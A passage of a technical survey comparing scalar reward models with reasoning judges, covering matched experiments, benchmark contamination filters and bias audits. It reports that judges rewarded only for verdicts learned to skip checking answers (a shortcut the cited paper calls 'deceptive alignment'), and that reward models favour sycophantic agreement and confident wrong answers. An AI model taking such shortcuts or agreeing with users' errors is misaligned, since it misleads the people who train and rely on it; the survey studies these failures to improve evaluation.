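Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model on HelpSteer3 for their comparison of 39 public datasets, and it averaged 68.2% across the seven benchmarks. It scored 70.4% on RM-Bench and 62.7% on JudgeBench, well below NVIDIA's 78.5% and 68.9%. Models trained on ten of the other datasets had higher averages, by at most 1.2 points.

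The most likely explanation is the size of the backbone. Liu and colleagues do not name the backbone in their description of the test, but they trained these models in the same way as their own, which have at most 8 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's has 70 billion.

Skywork's 2024 pairs show a similar gap. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them scores 64.7% on RM-Bench in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, while NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model scores about 76% with every prompt counted equally. The difference is roughly 11.5 points, the same as for HelpSteer3 when its results are weighted the same way. This suggests that the lower scores in Skywork's set-up come from the models, not from a fault in HelpSteer3.

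Training settings may also contribute. NVIDIA tried three learning rates for each dataset and evaluated several saved versions of each model. If Liu and colleagues used their early settings, with 256 pairs per update, their model received at most about 160 updates in one pass over HelpSteer3, half as many as NVIDIA's.

Both teams rank HelpSteer3 above HelpSteer2. In Skywork's test, training on HelpSteer3 gives scores 4.6 points higher on average than training on HelpSteer2, with gains of 4.1 points on RM-Bench and 1.6 on JudgeBench. HelpSteer3 also comes within half a point of a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs, which is about 17 times its size.

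## Matched experiments of 2026

NVIDIA trained its judges and scalar models on the same HelpSteer3 pairs, but the best judges used a backbone with extra reasoning training. Several 2026 papers remove this difference by keeping the backbone fixed and changing only how it produces a score, what it is rewarded for in training, or whether it reasons at length.

### A scalar model, a judge and a hybrid on one backbone

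*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares five reward models built on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. The training set has 43,201 prompts. About 70% are general requests and mathematics problems, and the rest cover science, code, safety and deceptively polished answers. Some prompts have up to eight answers, so the models learn to rank whole lists as well as pairs.

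The team started with 80,000 prompts and discarded 40% of them. To choose which, they trained small networks on 220 surface features of each prompt and answer, and threw out the examples that these networks predicted best. The models therefore had fewer chances to learn shortcuts. All of them shared this curated set, which leaves three main designs to compare:

- The scalar model scores each answer alone. Its loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer out of all of them, then the best of those left, and so on.
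- The generative model reads all the answers together, writes criteria, evaluates each answer and gives each a written score from 0.0 to 10.0. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its ranking agrees with the labels.
- The hybrid adds a second copy of the backbone. This copy reads the prompt, the answers and the written analysis, and outputs a number for each answer.

Lee and colleagues measured agreement on held-out prompts with Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings match. It counts the pairs of answers that both rankings put in the same order and those they put in opposite orders:

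τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Four answers form six pairs. If a model gets five of them in the right order and one in the wrong order, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a fully reversed one gives −1, and random rankings average 0. With only two answers, τ is either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.6 means that the model picked the right answer 80% of the time. (The team used a version that also adjusts for ties.)

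| Model | Written reasoning | Final score | τ on held-out prompts | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No | Number | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | Yes | Text | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | Yes | Text | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask hybrid | Yes | Number | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM (hybrid) | Yes | Number | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

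On held-out prompts from the training sources, the scalar model beats the trained generative model in all five subject areas. LatentRM, the better of the two hybrids, beats the scalar model in four of them. The exception is safety, where the scalar model ranks 96% of pairs correctly (τ = 0.929) and LatentRM ranks 92% correctly (τ = 0.850).

Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar model overfits and generalises worse to new benchmarks. That is true of RM-Bench, where it trails the trained generative model by 5.6 points. Nearly nine tenths of this gap comes from mathematics, and most of the rest from chat. On PPE Correctness, however, the scalar model leads the trained generative model by 1.8 points, and the untrained generative model beats both. Reinforcement learning generalised poorly to this benchmark, lowering the generative model's accuracy in every subject and leaving it at 50.0%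 in coding, the same as guessing.

### What the number adds and what the reasoning adds

The hybrids allow separate estimates of the value of reasoning and the value of a numeric output. The generative model and the multitask hybrid are trained to write their analyses with the same reward. The hybrid computes its number just before each written score, so both scores are based on the same analysis. Any difference in accuracy between the two models should come from how they express the score. The multitask hybrid and the scalar model both output numbers, so the difference in accuracy between them comes mainly from the analysis.

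| Change | τ | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add reasoning to a numeric score (scalar to multitask hybrid) | +0.033 | +6.0 | +6.1 |
| Replace the written score with a number (generative to multitask hybrid) | +0.118 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Train the reasoning to serve the number (multitask hybrid to LatentRM) | +0.006 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

Reasoning adds about six points on both PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. The numeric output adds even more on PPE Correctness but almost nothing on RM-Bench. A judge that does badly may therefore have produced a useful analysis and then converted it into a poor score. This could help explain why NVIDIA's judge scored below the scalar model with the same 70-billion-parameter backbone.

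The multitask hybrid rewards the writer for the τ of its own written scores. LatentRM ignores the written scores and rewards the writer with the log-probability that the numeric part gives to the correct ranking. Suppose two analyses of the same pair both lead to the right order, one with a score gap of 2.0 and the other with a gap of 0.5. Both have a τ of 1, but LatentRM gives the first a reward of log σ(2.0), or −0.13, and the second −0.47, so training favours the analysis that makes the right answer clearer. When the written scores were wrong, LatentRM's numbers still gave the right order more often than the multitask hybrid's did.

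The estimated gain from reasoning is probably somewhat too high. The scalar model scores each answer alone, while the hybrids compare all the answers, and Lee and colleagues did not test a model that reads the whole list and outputs numbers without an analysis. The hybrids also have twice as many parameters because they use two copies of the backbone. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the hybrids may be due to chance. On PPE's instruction-following questions, the scalar model does better than LatentRM, scoring 64.1% against 55.4%, even though a judge that writes could check each instruction in turn.

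The generative model's mixed results may also reflect its training objective. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2026), Feng, He and colleagues compared scalar and generative models on three preference datasets, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. They found that judges trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were often unstable and frequently worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model. They attribute this to the usual reward, which weights every pair equally, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

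Feng and colleagues put this weighting back. Their model writes a thought about each answer and then gives the probability, p, that it would reply "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?". The chosen answer wins with probability

p_chosen / (p_chosen + p_rejected)

and the strength of the training signal is one minus this value. If p is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the strength is 0.25. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.75. The team reports that this method consistently outperformed earlier ways of training generative models with reinforcement learning. Comparisons between scalar models and the judges of 2025 may therefore understate what written reasoning can do with a better objective.

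### 20,000 pairs with reasoning against 26 million without

F/S-RM, the judge with a fast mode and a slow mode, allows a rough test of whether reasoning can substitute for preference data. On the Qwen3-8B backbone, its slow mode averages 84.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 83.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 1,300 times as many preference pairs. Wu and colleagues took 14,621 of their 20,000 pairs from Skywork's 2024 set, 3,027 from a code dataset and 2,352 from a mathematics dataset.

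In the published figures, F/S-RM's lead over the Skywork model comes entirely from RM-Bench. But Wu and colleagues appear to weight every RewardBench and JudgeBench pair equally, while the Skywork scores are unweighted averages of the section scores. When both models are scored with unweighted section averages, F/S-RM's slow mode gets 90.9% on RewardBench, 2.8 points behind the Skywork model, and 75.7% on JudgeBench, 2.3 points ahead. The slow mode's average across the three benchmarks rises to 84.9%.

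The 4-billion-parameter versions are even closer. F/S-RM averages 76.9% in fast mode and 81.5% in slow mode, and the Skywork model of that size with a Qwen3 backbone averages 81.4%. On RM-Bench, Lee and colleagues' scalar model, also with 4 billion parameters, scored 75.7% and their multitask hybrid scored 81.7%, compared with 81.6% for Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues used a later release of the Qwen3 backbone and weighted subjects differently. In each case, adding written reasoning to a model trained on tens of thousands of examples raised its score to about the level Skywork reached with millions of pairs.

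The scores at each difficulty level of RM-Bench show that reasoning and curation do not make the same improvements.

| Model on Qwen3-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, fast | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| F/S-RM, slow | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

On the Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, F/S-RM's slow mode leads the Skywork model by 17.3 points. The fast mode, which writes nothing before its verdict, leads by 11.4, so most of the advantage must come from something other than written reasoning. The most likely cause is that F/S-RM reads both answers together and can compare their content, while a scalar model has to score a long, well-formatted answer without access to the other one. Reasoning helps at all three levels, and helps more on the Easy comparisons than on the Hard ones.

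Counting preference pairs also leaves out most of the data F/S-RM learned from. Its Qwen3 backbone had already learned to reason in writing from other training data. The slow mode uses that ability directly in place of preference data, which a scalar model cannot do, so a scalar model may need many more preference pairs to reach the same accuracy.

Preference training still helps the judge. Wu and colleagues first train the fast mode with a Bradley-Terry loss, then the slow mode with reinforcement learning. Without the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's slow mode scored 4.3 points lower on RewardBench, 4.8 lower on RM-Bench and 1.7 lower on JudgeBench. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 69.4% to 55.1% on JudgeBench because it often failed to reach a verdict. Both stages use the same 20,000 pairs, so the gain comes from learning from them in a second way, not from new data.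 Whether the slow mode would improve further with millions of curated pairs remains untested.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The usual reward for judges depends only on the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only this reward in the training pipeline.

The team, at Alibaba's Qwen group, used the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for their preferences. A language model turned the explanations for each pair into a checklist of specific points, such as "Response 1 makes a claim without evidence", and dropped vague praise. The team built a benchmark this way, with three to seven points per pair and an average of 4.4. The judge must list its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then matches those reasons to the checklist, and each reason can match only one point.

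The reward for the reasons is the average precision, a measure from information retrieval that favours lists with the relevant items near the top:

R_reasons = Σ (precision at rank k, for each matched reason k) / (number of human points)

Suppose people made three points, and the judge lists four reasons of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the reward is (1 + 0.67) / 3, or 0.56. If the matches came third and fourth, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or 0.28. The final reward multiplies this by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong:

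R = R_reasons · R_verdict

| Backbone and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 55.8% | 80.6% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | 66.9% | 86.7% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 65.6% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% |

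The last four columns are the subjects of JudgeBench. When the reasons were rewarded, the JudgeBench score rose by 9.1 points for the smaller judge and 6.3 for the larger one, and the RM-Bench score rose by 3.1 and 2.2. More than half of the additional JudgeBench pairs judged correctly are knowledge questions, 17 of 32 for the smaller judge and 12 of 22 for the larger. This is surprising because giving a judge more room to reason has, on its own, helped least on such questions.

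During training, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but the version also rewarded for its reasons did better on new tests. To find out what the version trained on verdicts alone had learned, Wang and colleagues compared its reasons with human ones on HelpSteer3 prompts. Before training, the judge's reasons covered 25% of the points humans made. This fell to 21% after training on verdicts alone and rose to 37% after training on both verdicts and reasons.

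The judge's reasons also changed. When training rewarded only verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training rewarded reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. Checking an answer takes work and often doesn't change the verdict, so a judge rewarded only for verdicts learns to skip it. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model hiding its real goals, but the results show only that the judge relied on shortcuts.

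Finished models can also choose the answer people prefer for reasons that differ from people's. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3 both chose the answer that people preferred. o3-mini's reasons were that the answer claimed to keep to the limit and that it used emoji. o3 checked the lengths and found that the other answer never named the product. Across the test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones about half as often as o3's.

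The JudgeBench gain is good evidence that what a judge learns to write affects its verdicts, and that the standard reward loses part of the benefit of reasoning. It is weaker evidence on the choice between reasoning and data, because the new reward also adds data, in the form of checklists that record why an answer won as well as which one did. People wrote the contents of those checklists. Even the best models Wang and colleagues tested matched only about 40% of the human points, so they doubt that language models could yet replace the annotators.

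Training the judge to name the flaws that people notice could improve its internal representation of an answer, so the improved verdicts may not depend on the written list either. The same training might also help a scalar model. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

### Reasoning on and off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested judges that had not been specially trained to judge. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning, so the team ran the same weights in both modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with almost the same instructions. With reasoning off, the model still wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment measures the value of long reasoning over a short explanation.

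| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Tokens, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19 times |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6 times |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6 times |

The gains are about as large as those in the other matched experiments. Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.9% at about four times the cost, but the two versions have different weights, so this gain includes the effect of distillation.

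Across all three benchmarks, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse there. The differences between tasks can be large, as F/S-RM's two modes show.

| F/S-RM on Qwen3-8B | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 |
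| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini showed much the same pattern on JudgeBench when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. Because the two models are unrelated, the pattern is more likely to come from the tasks rather than from either model.

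One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows why reasoning helps when judging mathematics. The problem is to count how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the correct count is 8. The judge compared two answers, one of which miscounted the contribution of 49. It chose the wrong answer with reasoning off, because that answer's explanation was more detailed, but with reasoning on it did the calculation and chose the correct one.

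Reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In a medical question from JudgeBench, the judge with reasoning off picked the better answer after a short comparison. With reasoning on, it decided that the question was mainly about testing a patient's sense of vibration, argued about the correct frequency of the tuning fork, and rejected the better answer for choosing a different option. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant considerations that longer analysis introduces. On easy questions, the extra text is unnecessary. For example, both modes rejected an answer that attributed the colour of Mars to copper oxide instead of iron oxide.

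Wu and colleagues counted how often each of these things happens. They recorded 700 judgements on JudgeBench, two for each pair.

| Benchmark | Both modes right | Only slow right | Only fast right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| RM-Bench | 76.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| JudgeBench | 46.4% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 wrong verdicts and replaced 127 right ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 7.6 points. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a judge that is unsure of a hard pair may give different verdicts on two attempts in the same mode. A system that always chose the better mode for each pair would reach 90.3%.

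Reasoning takes more time than the number of tokens suggests. On one A100 graphics processor, the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM took 0.12 seconds for a fast verdict and 27 seconds for a slow one. A million comparisons, run one after another, would take about 33 hours in fast mode and 7,500 hours in slow mode. Processing many comparisons at once would shorten both times.

### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

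Since the two modes usually agree, a judge could avoid most of the extra computation by reasoning only on pairs where it matters, but those pairs are hard to identify in advance. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the Qwen3 models to decide whether a pair required reasoning, the models output "yes" at least 99.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small separate network, called RACER, to choose the mode. It looks for the policy with the highest expected accuracy whose expected cost stays within a budget C:

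maximise E[verdict is right], subject to E[cost] ≤ C

Token use is given as a multiple of the tokens in a short explanation. Because real prompts may differ from the training prompts, RACER also gives extra weight to the training examples on which its choices do worst. It can do the same for the examples that use the most tokens, which makes it less likely to exceed the token budget on new data.

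With the two Llama-based judges, RACER reached 80.9% accuracy using 2.9 times as much compute as a short explanation. Reasoning about every pair gave 79.9% with 4.1 times as much, and reasoning about randomly chosen pairs gave 76.1% with 3.2 times as much. Selective reasoning can thus be slightly more accurate than reasoning about every pair, because it avoids some of the cases where reasoning makes the judgment worse.

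F/S-RM uses its own fast verdict to decide whether to reason, so it needs no separate network. It measures the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and the total probability of words that are not verdicts. If both measures indicate doubt, it goes on to reason. This let it stop after the fast verdict in 39% of cases. Of those 5,687 verdicts, 214 were wrong, and the slow mode would have corrected 64 of them. The average time per comparison fell by 27%, but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard enough to trigger reasoning.

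*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces E-GRM, a model that first answers the same prompt several times without long reasoning. If at least 80% of the answers agree, it returns the shared answer. Otherwise it writes several long analyses, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed only the short answers.

On RM-Bench, E-GRM scored 70.1% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone and 76.4% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The RM-R1 judges of the same sizes, which reason about every pair, scored 70.2% and 76.1%. E-GRM skips the long analysis on easier pairs, and this doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy.

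Agreement between runs is an imperfect sign of certainty, though. If a judge picked between two answers at random, five short runs would still agree at least four to one 37.5% of the time, and ten runs would reach the 80% threshold 11% of the time. A judge with a consistent bias towards longer answers would almost always give the same verdict across runs. F/S-RM's confidence measures have the same weakness, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict.

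The table sets out what each of the six studies kept the same and what it changed.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B backbone, 43,201 training prompts | Scalar, generative or hybrid model | Reasoning adds about 6 points to a numeric score on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. On held-out prompts, the scalar model beats the generative one and the hybrids beat both. |
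| Feng and colleagues | Three preference datasets | Scalar model or generative model, and the training objective | Ordinary reinforcement learning often does worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model. Restoring the Bradley-Terry weighting helps. |
| Wu and colleagues | One set of weights, 20,000 training pairs | Immediate verdict or written analysis | Reasoning adds 6.6 points on average at 8 billion parameters, and brings the model level with a scalar model trained on 26 million pairs. |
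| Wang and colleagues | Backbone, preference pairs, training pipeline | Reward for the verdict alone or for verdict and reasons | Rewarding the reasons adds 6.3 to 9.1 points on JudgeBench, with the help of human explanations. |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights of each Qwen3 model | Short explanation or long reasoning | Long reasoning adds 4.5 to 8.3 points, mostly in mathematics and coding, for 6 to 19 times the tokens. |
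| Xue and colleagues | One judge at each size | Long reasoning only when short answers disagree | About 58% of samples need no long reasoning, and RM-Bench accuracy is about the same as RM-R1's. |

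## Whether the benchmark lead holds outside the benchmarks

Most of the evidence for curated scalar models comes from seven public benchmarks. A lead on them would overstate a model's quality if its training data contained versions of the test questions, if it had biases the benchmarks don't measure, or if it worked poorly when developers used it to train a chatbot.

### Filters for copied test questions

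To keep benchmark questions out of the training data, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with the opening prompt of any benchmark item. When they inspected the flagged pairs, about 23% were false alarms.

The team later ran a stricter check for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompt and both answers. Short phrases such as "what is the capital of" are common, so the team used a large Qwen3 model to review the new matches and found no real contamination. That version of Qwen3 dates from July 2025, the month Skywork released its models, so the check probably came after training.

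Both checks depend on identical runs of words, so paraphrases can pass. One of the five tests behind PPE Correctness is MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One exercise is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." It has only ten words, so it cannot contain a 13-gram, and even an exact copy would pass the first check unless the benchmark or the filter treats such short prompts differently. The second check would catch the copy but not the paraphrase "Turn a list that holds other lists into one flat list", which shares no five-word run with the original. The Qwen3 model would not catch the paraphrase either, because the model reviewed only pairs that the word search had flagged.

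### How much reworded questions could matter

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, even if the wording differs. A program found the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

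Every MBPP test problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. A 13-gram filter removed only 0.1% of the duplicates for MBPP and 6.1% for CodeForces. All the filters tried removed a combined 0.6% and 10.9%, respectively. Olmo 3's preference pairs also contained duplicates. Skywork's pool may have the same problem, since four of the 39 public datasets that Liu and colleagues tested were preference mixtures made for the previous version of Olmo.

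To measure how duplicates in training data affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning test with no duplicates in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They wrote four reworded versions of each question in one half of the test and mixed these 500 examples with 9,500 ordinary ones. Each question therefore had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes over the data, three language models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated half than models trained without duplicates. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no duplicates in the data.

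These figures cannot be subtracted directly from Skywork's scores. The language models trained on full worked solutions for ten passes. A reward model learns only which of two answers is better, and Skywork's models appear to have made a single pass. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the other half after five passes. On a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily reworded ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

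RewardBench 2 offers an indirect check for test questions leaking into the training data, because it came out shortly before the Skywork models and most of its prompts were previously unpublished. The Llama-3.1-8B model leads INF-ORM by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 9.8 on JudgeBench and 13 to 19 on PPE, RMB and RM-Bench. Leakage would probably make the lead smaller on the newest benchmark, as it is, but the benchmarks also test different things. Without the ties domain, where Skywork's models are weak, the lead on RewardBench 2 is 10.2 points, slightly larger than on JudgeBench.

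The scores may therefore be inflated, but this evidence does not show that they are. To test this directly, researchers could search the 26 million curated pairs for reworded benchmark items or compare the models on newly written questions.

### Benchmark scores as a stopping rule

A developer can also overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its items. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers stop curating when another million pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score. Developers who follow this rule use the benchmarks to help choose the training set, so the benchmarks are no longer an independent test of it.

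A threshold of 0.3 points is also close to chance variation. If two equally good versions of a model disagreed on 10% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, their JudgeBench scores would typically differ by about 1.7 points, which alone changes an average over six benchmarks by about 0.3.

Liu and colleagues recommend this rule to others. In their own Stage 1, they relied on the gold pairs to choose between models, although they also tracked benchmark scores.

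### Biases that remain after curation

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues looked for biases in five scalar models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has the same Llama-3.1-8B backbone as Skywork's main model, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what Skywork's data and training changed. The fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

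The length test uses school mathematics problems. For each one, the team generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171) and a padded version of the right answer (477). The other tests in the table use questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In the hedging test, the right answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the test of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right.

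| | Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork, Qwen3-8B | Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right answer at normal length | 75.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 49.5% |
| Prefers the right answer when padded | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 56.2% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 30.6 points | 22.6 points | 9.4 points |
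| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | 30.8% | 23.7% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 63.3% |

The DeBERTa model gives long answers higher scores, while the four newer models penalise them. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers curated the newer models' data to remove the preference for length. Skywork's Llama model loses 7.5 points when answers are padded and Ai2's model loses 25, so Skywork's data seems to have avoided much of this problem. The Skywork model scored 97.0% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more attractive style, so it doesn't simply score short answers higher. It may penalise padding in particular, as many users would, but it should still score a padded right answer above a wrong one.

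Curation does not seem to have helped with hedged answers, because all three Skywork models lose more accuracy on them than Ai2's. On the mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged right answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the confident one higher in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. A chatbot trained with these scores could learn not to express uncertainty.

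**Sycophancy.** Skywork's Llama model agrees with wrong suggestions about half as often as Ai2's, which suggests that its training data helped. But it still agrees with them on nearly a third of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Pointwise models avoid the position bias of pairwise judges, but the order of options inside the user's question can still affect them. When mathematics questions listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork's Llama model was 24.3 points more accurate if the correct answer came first instead of last. On the other three datasets, the gap was at most 3.1 points.

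Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the others did, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The average absolute correlation was 0.11 for Skywork's Llama model and 0.10 for DeBERTa, so curation brought no visible improvement. For some language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4. Language models wrote at least part of nearly all of Skywork's pairs, and correcting the labels doesn't change the source of the answers.

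### Which biases a simple correction removes

Some of these biases are easy to reduce without retraining. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues take the reward model's final internal values for padded and ordinary right answers and average each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents padding. For any new answer with internal values h, they subtract the part that lies along p:

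h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

In a standard scalar model, the score is a weighted sum of these values, r = w · h, so the corrected score is

r_corrected = r − (p · h)(p · w)

If an answer scores 4.0, with p · h = −2.0 and p · w = −0.5, the correction lowers its score to 3.0. If p · h is 2.0 instead, the score rises to 5.0. An answer with no component along p keeps its score.

The length correction raised accuracy on padded correct answers from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model and from 56.2% to 75.5% for Ai2's. For Skywork's Llama model, accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which could be due to chance.

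A similar correction cut the same Llama model's hedging penalty from 27.1 points to 0.8, but it also weakened the model's reasonable preference for correct answers stated without hedging. On questions the model ranked correctly, it preferred the hedged version of the right answer at most 7% of the time before the correction and 26% to 41% of the time afterward, depending on the dataset.

Applying the corrections together lowered the Llama model's RewardBench 2 accuracy from 89.4% to 88.9%, so they did little harm to its general ability. (Fein and colleagues' figures for this benchmark are higher than Skywork's.) But the correction for option order only reduced the gap on mathematics questions from 24.3 points to 19.1.

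Sycophancy was harder to remove. The team could not reduce the model's agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They expect model style to be hard to correct this way too, because it is mixed up with the content of the answers.

### Stereotypes in INF-ORM

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on social bias, safety and ethics, and examined five in detail. Two of these five, INF-ORM and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, were trained on the same preference pairs. None of the 27 is a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the results describe scalar models from before the large curation project.

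The StereoSet test pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that goes against it. An unbiased model would choose the stereotypical sentence about half the time.

| Type of stereotype | INF-ORM chooses the stereotype | Skywork's 2024 model chooses the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 64% |
| Profession | 61% | 58% |
| Race | 44% | 43% |
| Religion | 44% | 40% |
| All pairs | 53% | 51% |

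The totals look almost neutral only because the biases cancel out. Both models lean towards stereotypes about gender and profession and away from those about race. The religion figures come from just 78 pairs, so they could be due to chance.

On another test, which used sentence pairs that differed only in their pronouns, Skywork's 2024 model scored the "he" version higher than the "she" version in 73% of cases, while INF-ORM showed no clear preference. The shared preference data alone therefore doesn't explain the bias. The two models differ in backbone and size, and INF added grades to the preference data.

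Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the prompt's wording could change the results. When they added an instruction to complete the sentence, the 73% fell to 61%. On a test of everyday ethics, INF-ORM preferred the acceptable action 39.4% of the time when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, and 99.6% of the time when the prompt asked for an acceptable action. A low score in such an audit may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format rather than a lack of moral knowledge.

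RewardBench does not measure these differences well. Across 24 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the safety, morality and ethics tests, but models with higher scores were no better at avoiding gender stereotypes.

Neither audit included a reasoning judge, so they cannot show whether judges have fewer of these biases. A judge that works out the answer for itself might resist a user's wrong suggestion more often. But several judges were trained on Skywork's 2024 pairs and may have learned the same preferences from them.

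### Agreement with people on private pairs

Liu and colleagues also compared their models with human judgements on a private set of preference pairs. Their Llama-3.1-8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 75.6% and the 1.7-billion-parameter one 71.0%.

These results are less favourable to the Skywork models than the public benchmarks are.

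| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Lead over GPT-4o, average of seven benchmarks | Lead on PPE Preference | Lead on the private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.8 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +7.4 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.4 | +9.6 | +6.9 |

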